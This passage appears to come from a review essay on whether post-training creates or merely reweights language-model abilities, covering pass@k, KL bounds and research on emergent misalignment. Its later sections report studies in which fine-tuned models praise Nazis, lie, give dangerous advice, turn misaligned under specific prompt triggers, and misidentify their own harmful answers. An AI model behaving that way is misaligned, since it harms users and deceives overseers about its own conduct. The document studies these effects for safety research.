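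Drawing more samples per prompt also makes rare successes easier to find. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 16 samples contain at least one success 1.6 per cent of the time, and 512 samples do so 40 per cent of the time. ProRL used 16 samples per prompt and stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. When Liu and colleagues continued from that point with 512, accuracy started rising again. This shows that the model could still improve, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that it could solve problems the pretrained model could not.

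### Small steps to a place no sample would reach

Suppose a problem needs ten steps in a row, and a pretrained model gets each one right with probability 0.05. It solves the whole problem about once in 10¹³ attempts, so training on that problem alone would fail because no feasible batch contains a success. If the training set also has easy problems that need only one of the steps each, the model solves these one time in 20, which is often enough for training to reinforce. An exact tilt with β at about 0.19 then raises the probability of getting each step right to 0.9. If that improvement carries over to the long problem, the model solves it 35 per cent of the time.

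Each change here is an ordinary reweighting of something the model already did, but the result lies far outside the model's accessible support. Pass@k can't distinguish this from a wholly new skill. The tuning objective treats each prompt separately, so the carryover from one prompt to others needs another explanation.

The clearest apparent cases of new ability have this structure. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model that reads images to find its way through mazes. On mazes with at least five steps or two turns, the original model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts. The trained model solved about 10 per cent of mazes with two turns, and some that were longer than any in its training set. The paper infers that the original model could not have solved these mazes in any number of attempts, which is too strong. For a single maze, 512 failures only show that the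 success rate was probably below 0.6 per cent, and multiplying the odds by 19 would raise 0.6 per cent to 10. The lack of any success across many mazes implies a much lower average rate, but doesn't show that it was zero. The original model sometimes solved shorter mazes, which presumably gave the training some successes to build on.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. Each agent had 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. The original model solved 77, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a model trained to imitate expert examples for the same training questions solved 73. The reinforcement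 learning model's lead over the original grew with the number of attempts, rather than shrinking until the original overtook it.

The counts are small, however. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, and if the two models were equally capable, a split at least that favourable would happen about 11 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems without the tool, which the training didn't cover, the same model gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation is firmer, with nine questions that only the reinforcement-trained model solved and one that only the imitator did. Zhai and colleagues call the result a genuine expansion, but they attribute it to training that shifted the model toward those of its existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer.

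*KARL* (2026) makes a similar claim for search agents on weaker grounds. After three rounds of training, an agent did better with two attempts than its base model with 16. Reweighting explains this easily. If training raises the success rate per attempt from 0.1 to 0.6, the trained agent succeeds at least once in two attempts 84 per cent of the time, while the base model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 81 per cent of the time. The odds of success on a single attempt have grown by a factor of only 13.5.

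Training doesn't always make use of what a model can already do. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, found short phrases that predict failure in models trained by reinforcement learning. All 56 recorded attempts in which Qwen3-4B wrote "the inverse of A" failed. Nearly half of the questions with a failed attempt were solved in another attempt, so those questions were within the model's reach. Training still did little to improve what the model wrote after such phrases, because it learns how to continue from them only through the few successes it samples there. Wang and Chen retrieved passages containing such phrases from a pretraining corpus, trained the original model further on 35 million tokens of them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Half of the solutions containing "the inverse of A" then succeeded. The additional pretraining data supplied the missing skill, which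 reinforcement learning could then build on.

### Conditioning with outside help

Supervised training can bring in behaviour that another model or a person produced, so a gain in reach after such training may not be evidence of what the starting model could do. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored above its pretrained version at every k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average over five starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, the method trains the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of what it can solve before applying reinforcement learning. The method chooses these problems to supply successes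 that the model couldn't find. The result shows that a little outside information can extend reach considerably when reinforcement learning follows it, but doesn't show that reward alone extends reach.

A newer method, described in *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026), makes the relation to conditioning explicit. It starts from expert solutions, such as chemistry answers written by GPT-5, and aims to produce training examples that keep the expert's information but stay as close as possible to what the model itself would write. To do this, it defines a class of acceptable solutions and looks for the distribution on that class with the smallest KL divergence from the model. That distribution is the model's own distribution conditioned on the class, as Williams's result on certainty implies.

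Sampling from that conditional by trial and error would take far too long, because the model rarely solves these problems. Karan and colleagues instead start with the expert's solution and revise it repeatedly. At each step, the model, with the expert solution in its context, keeps the first part of its current draft and rewrites the rest. The procedure accepts the new draft if the model assigns it a higher probability than the current one without the expert solution in context. After ten steps for each block of text, they fine-tune the model on the results.

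On a chemistry test, the method raised Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 32.8 to 58.3 per cent. Its pass@k stayed well above the original model's up to very large k, and some problems went from no successes at the largest k to success rates as high as 67.2 per cent. Karan and colleagues take this as evidence of fundamentally stronger capabilities.

Part of the test is multiple choice, which complicates the claim. A model guessing at random among four options has a 99 per cent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. The problems the original model never solved must therefore be open questions, such as balancing an equation, or multiple-choice questions on which it kept giving the same wrong letter. Correcting a repeated wrong answer is useful, but it may not require a new skill. The original model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, had also already been post-trained, which may have narrowed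 its range of answers, so its pretrained version might have solved problems that it did not.

Even so, the trained model in this experiment does things that the starting model practically never did, even though the training target is a conditional of the starting model. GPT-5 supplied the missing information about where the acceptable solutions lay in an enormous space of texts. Li and Liu argue more generally that whether training creates capabilities depends on where the candidate behaviour comes from, not on the name of the method. The mixed results of supervised training support them. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on a shared set of mathematics problems, supervised training kept or widened the reach of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. In Zhai and colleagues' search experiment, reinforcement learning widened reach and supervised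 training narrowed it.

### Preference tuning and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Nearly all of these curves come from tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Pass@k is hard to apply to preference tuning because someone has to decide what score counts as a success and then judge thousands of responses. If a reward model does the judging, a large enough sample will include responses that pass only because of the reward model's errors, the equivalent of lucky guesses. People would have to read the passing responses, as Yue and colleagues read the rare solutions in mathematics.

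Li and Liu classify many forms of instruction following, format control and style as demonstration-covered elicitation, though they argue for this rather than measure it. The idea goes back to *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), in which researchers at Meta and elsewhere fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference tuning, and got a capable assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Lambert now rejects. So few examples can't have taught the model much about the world, which supports the hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, at least for the questions the experiment covered. The experiment doesn't show what preference tuning would have added.

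Later tests gave different results for style and skill. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that three worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, made strong pretrained models follow instructions about as well as their tuned versions. Some of those versions had been through RLHF, so this is fairly direct evidence that the pretrained models could already produce the helpful manner that RLHF produces. Qi and colleagues' forced openings suggest the same for refusals, since starting the response with a few words of apology made pretrained models nearly as safe as tuned ones. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that a handful of fine-tuning examples was enough to set a model's style, but its scores on mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising as the number of examples grew. That counts against the claim that post-training teaches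 only style. It is weaker evidence that training created the skills, because making a rare behaviour reliable can also take many examples.

The KL divergence gives another check, and it needs no judge. Sort the responses to a prompt into those that show some behaviour and those that don't. Merging responses in this way can't increase the divergence, so if tuning raised the behaviour's probability from p to q, the divergence on that prompt is at least

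q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Raising a behaviour's probability on a prompt from one in a million to one half requires a divergence of at least 6.2 nats from the pretrained model, and raising it from one in 1,000 to one half requires at least 2.8. If a tuned model diverges by less than 2.8 nats on a prompt, any behaviour in half its responses already appeared in more than one in 1,000 of the pretrained model's responses to that prompt. A larger divergence doesn't show that the behaviour used to be rarer, since slight changes of style add up over a long answer.

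## What changes inside the model

Comparing outputs shows how far tuning moved a model, but not what changed in the network. In the output-level account, the exact tilt specifies only the probabilities of responses, so any two networks with the same probabilities satisfy it equally well. In the persona account, the network represents characters before tuning starts, and tuning acts on those representations. Evidence from inside the network therefore bears mainly on the persona account.

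Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, and little comes from preference tuning. The models were usually chat models that developers had already tuned.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data covered none of these subjects. The team called this emergent misalignment. A second model scored each answer, and an answer counted as misaligned if it got below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 pre-registered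 questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The persona account predicts this difference, because code that a user requested is weak evidence about the character who wrote it.

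The rates of misaligned answers are harder to explain. In the invented example with three personas, three samples were enough to make the malicious one the most likely. After 6,000 samples, a Bayesian would have no doubt left, yet only a fifth of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were misaligned. The malicious character may usually answer normally, training may give each example much less weight than Bayes's rule would, or the model may have learned something narrower than a malicious character.

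### Misalignment that depends on context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the narrower reading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked the models the usual questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code in training | Formatting instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
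|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Any share up to 90% | No | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |

A Bayesian can explain this pattern. The chat examples are evidence against an assistant who is malicious everywhere. If such an assistant gave a harmless answer 80 per cent of the time, the probability of 100 harmless answers in a row would be about one in five billion. An assistant who is malicious only around code fits all the data. But once the Bayesian allows for assistants whose behaviour depends on context, the explanation can fit many more results and predicts fewer of them.

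Dubiński and colleagues also retested the educational control. GPT-4.1 trained on this data still gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but the rate was 7.1 per cent when a note about preparing class materials accompanied them. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. If the teacher's request had fully explained the insecure code, training on it should not have raised the rate in any context. Small differences in likelihood may have added up over 6,000 examples, though GPT-4o reached only 0.3 per cent with the same note.

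### Inoculation prompting

The educational control works as a form of inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt that asks for an unwanted trait during supervised fine-tuning, then remove it afterwards. In a toy example, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English but still often used capitals.

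The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, on examples of cheating for reward, and on a third data set in which the assistant merely had unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. A similarly worded placebo prompt that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect.

Inoculation can also be explained without the characters that the persona account relies on. In supervised training, the push to raise the target token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. If a prompt raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Tan and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which less surprising data put less pressure on the model to change overall. A Bayesian also learns little from what she already expected, so the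 success of inoculation is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

A further experiment shows that inoculation depends on what the model associates with a prompt. The team first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then protected against learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction, while "You are Alice" gave weaker protection against capitals. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Nevan Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training inoculate against it better, with exceptions. In one case, inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning the empathy the researchers wanted it to learn.

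Other results suggest that models learn to associate behaviour with a prompt's wording. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on personal details that matched Hitler's biography, under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the trained models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler, compared with 31 per cent of the time after ordinary training. With the training prompt, they nearly always did. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced the claim at substantial rates, though the results varied greatly between runs. The meaning of that instruction gives no reason to adopt the character. Models trained with a different inoculation prompt did not show this effect.

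The team also tried supervised training on the model's own responses, since reinforcement learning trains on those. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the same prompt came before unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's responses. With harmless prompts that were worded similarly, the rate was zero.

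*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea earlier, in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. When later trained on risky advice, its models gave misaligned answers outside the training domain 17 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent without the intervention. Inoculation prompting did about as well outside that domain and better within it.

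### A persona subspace that exists before harmful tuning

If tuning selects a character that the network already represents, researchers should be able to find that representation before tuning and interfere with it. Mohammed Nadaf tries this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. He ran each response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was the same both times, any difference in the activations, the numbers passed between layers, reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subject areas, he kept the four main directions of difference in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The directions from different areas overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

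Nadaf then intervened on these shared directions, the persona subspace, while fine-tuning the model on bad advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |
| Fine-tuning with weight updates along the subspace blocked | 26.6% |

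The last figure compares with 26.7 per cent for a matching run without the block. Presumably the network can move its activations along the subspace through weight changes in other directions.

The results support the persona account's claim that harmful tuning amplifies something already present in the model. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, which would prevent misalignment without showing how tuning normally produces it. When he removed the subspace only after training, while the model generated its answers, misalignment fell by about a third.

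He also measured the first training step on insecure code and on the educational version of the same code. The insecure version pushed the model further toward misaligned answers than the educational version did in 69 per cent of the groups of test prompts. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push they shared, and ordinary chat data pushed the model in that direction more strongly than insecure code did. After full training, the insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The contrast in behaviour that is the best evidence for the persona account didn't appear in this model.

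Another test spread a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects. If training revises a belief about the author, bad advice on several subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount on one. Training on the mixture raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats, which was 12.6 nats more than adding together the weight changes from four separate runs. That fits the prediction, but the difference is only a tenth of the total rise, and a harmless mixture produced a rise of 115 nats.

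### Steering single features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can label many of these features by reading the text that activates them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used such dictionaries to compare harmful and harmless supervised fine-tunes of four open chat models. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and weakened features for refusal and the assistant's identity.

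They then steered the models by adding single features to the activations. Of 126 candidate features, 25 made a harmlessly tuned model misaligned but still coherent. The strongest raised the misalignment rate of Gemma 3 27B to 62 per cent, while harmful fine-tuning had reached at most 35 per cent. Subtracting one feature also cut the rate in the misaligned Gemma 2 to about 1 per cent, and strengthening an assistant-role feature in Llama cut it from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. Randomly chosen features almost never produced coherent misalignment.

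Steering shows that a feature can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning causes misalignment through that feature. How much training strengthened a feature didn't predict how well steering with it worked. The method also tracks only features already in the dictionary, so it couldn't detect new ones.

To find where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most strongly. Many described fictional villains, domination or abuse. Fine-tuning models on these documents, reformatted as the assistant's replies, didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6 per cent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers a third of the time. The team also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised the rate to as much as 10.4 per cent, with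 few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0 per cent in the same setting, so both the content and the form of the text mattered.

The failure of human-written text is hard to explain with a simple version of the persona account, in which any text by or about a villain makes a villain more likely. The evidence may have to be about the Assistant. A web page placed where the assistant's reply would go is evidence that the reply will be a web page, and the models trained on unedited documents did often produce such text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic dialogue does this efficiently.

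### Damage to the characters themselves

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Davi Bastos Costa and Renato Vicente tested whether training on insecure code damages a model's personas as well as changing the weight on each one. They asked models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and to answer 30 moral questions ten times each on a scale from 0 to 5. Changing the weights on the Assistant's possible characters doesn't necessarily change how well the model plays a tour guide.

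After training on insecure code, all four models gave more extreme ratings. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73 per cent of its answers, compared with 19 per cent before training and 48 per cent after training on secure code. Its answers in character also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as the inverse of the average spread between repeated answers, and across the four models consistency fell by an average of 75 per cent, so the spread roughly quadrupled.

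However, fine-tuning on secure code also lowered consistency by 60 per cent, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. The rest might come from a malicious or sarcastic Assistant persona that role-plays carelessly. To test one form of this explanation, Costa and Vicente asked GPT-4o to look up numbers in a table and answer in the same format. It made no mistakes in 300 attempts, which rules out a general failure to follow instructions but not carelessness confined to role play.

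They also examined activations in Qwen3-235B for 1,000 characters and estimated the effective number of directions that carried the differences between them. At the final layer, this number was 10.5 per cent lower after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than the change after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. Overall, the evidence suggests some damage to the characters but doesn't show that the damage causes the misalignment.

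*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* examines whether the new character describes itself accurately. Anietta Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful data sets. They then asked each resulting model whether it better fit the description of a well-behaved AI system or that of a misaligned one.

| Training data | Harmful answer in at least one of ten runs | Chose the misaligned description |
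|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medicine | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models in the last three rows also tended not to identify their harmful answers as their own. When asked to pick its own response from a pair, the insecure-code model chose correctly for 97 per cent of its harmless answers but only 14 per cent of its very harmful ones.

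These models may have learned a malicious character who lies about itself, as a defender of the persona account could argue. But nothing in the account predicts that training on security advice would produce such a character while training on medical advice would produce one who is open about its malice. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the activation directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular. If traits can change separately, one trait is weaker evidence about another, and the persona account relies on such evidence to explain why narrow training affects other behaviour.

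### Processing the prompt and writing the answer

A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token it has processed. The model reads this store, the KV cache, when it processes later tokens. Loos and Eberle (2026) used the cache in *KV-Cache Patching* to separate two ways fine-tuning could change behaviour. They let a fine-tuned model process the prompt, then had the original model write the answer from the fine-tuned model's cache. They also did the reverse. In one variant, the fine-tuned model also processed the answer's tokens after the original model chose them.

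They trained three chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, using supervised fine-tuning with small add-on weight matrices. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the original model along with the cache. Dispositions, including sycophancy and misalignment from bad advice, transferred substantially. In one case, the original Qwen2.5-7B never gave misaligned answers with its own cache. With the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, it gave them 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Capabilities such as extracting records into a fixed format generally didn't transfer. Fine-tuned models using the original model's cache lost most of their new habits and dispositions but kept more of their capabilities.

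This is good evidence that the original models could already produce the habits and dispositions, since their own weights generated the words. It also fits the view that tuning changes which persona the prompt elicits, while a new skill requires a change in how the answer is written. But German replies follow the same pattern as misalignment, and speaking German isn't a persona. The experiment therefore supports the claim that tuning selects existing behaviors rather than installing new ones more clearly than it supports the claim that tuning selects personas. It doesn't bear on output-level conditioning, which doesn't specify where in the network a change occurs.

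The division also depends on how the model is trained. With higher learning rates, or when Loos and Eberle trained all the weights, fine-tuned models kept more of their fine-tuned behaviour when using the original model's cache. When the original model used a fully fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt alone, it was misaligned at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for the fine-tuned models themselves. Loos and Eberle note that other researchers have trained caches that carry capabilities, so their own result describes what ordinary fine-tuning stores in a cache rather than the limits of what a cache can hold.

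### From pretraining to preference tuning

The "original" models in these experiments had already been through post-training, so the representations that harmful tuning drew on might have come from that stage rather than from pretraining. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried to rebuild the direction that controls refusal in a Gemma chat model from the features of an autoencoder trained on the pretrained model. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction, compared with 0.98 for an autoencoder that had further training on chat data. Squaring these figures shows that the two sets of features capture about 74 and 96 per cent of the direction, respectively. Most of what refusal uses was therefore available before chat training.

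Tuning probably adds some features to the model, but fewer than early counts implied. Researchers can look for these features with a crosscoder, which fits one dictionary of features to the pretrained and chat models at once. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that most of the features that appear to belong only to the chat model are suspect under the standard method, because it can shrink a feature to zero in the pretrained model even when that model uses it. A smaller number do seem specific to the chat model.

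The most direct evidence on preference tuning comes from Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from every stage of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for traits such as "evil" from versions early in pretraining and found that adding them to the finished 7-billion-parameter chat model still steered the same traits. The paper also found that these personas were suppressed mainly during direct preference optimisation, while supervised fine-tuning had uneven effects. In this model, preference tuning therefore seems to have weakened personas that pretraining had formed, as the persona account predicts. However, an optimiser with no beliefs might well do the same, because adjusting an existing direction is usually easier than building a new one.

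Results from fine-tuning on harmful demonstrations may not carry over in detail to preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in a response, while direct preference optimisation follows the difference between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. Where both responses begin with the same words, those gradients cancel. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that, in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the entries in the gradient difference were close to zero, compared with 4 to 20 per cent in the supervised gradient.

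The same holds for evidence about character. If both responses in a pair contain the same security hole and differ only in tone, the comparison favours personas with the preferred tone and provides almost no evidence about security. The effects of preference tuning might therefore spread less than those of supervised training because it changes less, or spread more because each pair isolates a single trait. Testing these possibilities would require training separate copies of the same model, one on harmful demonstrations and the other on matched preference pairs.
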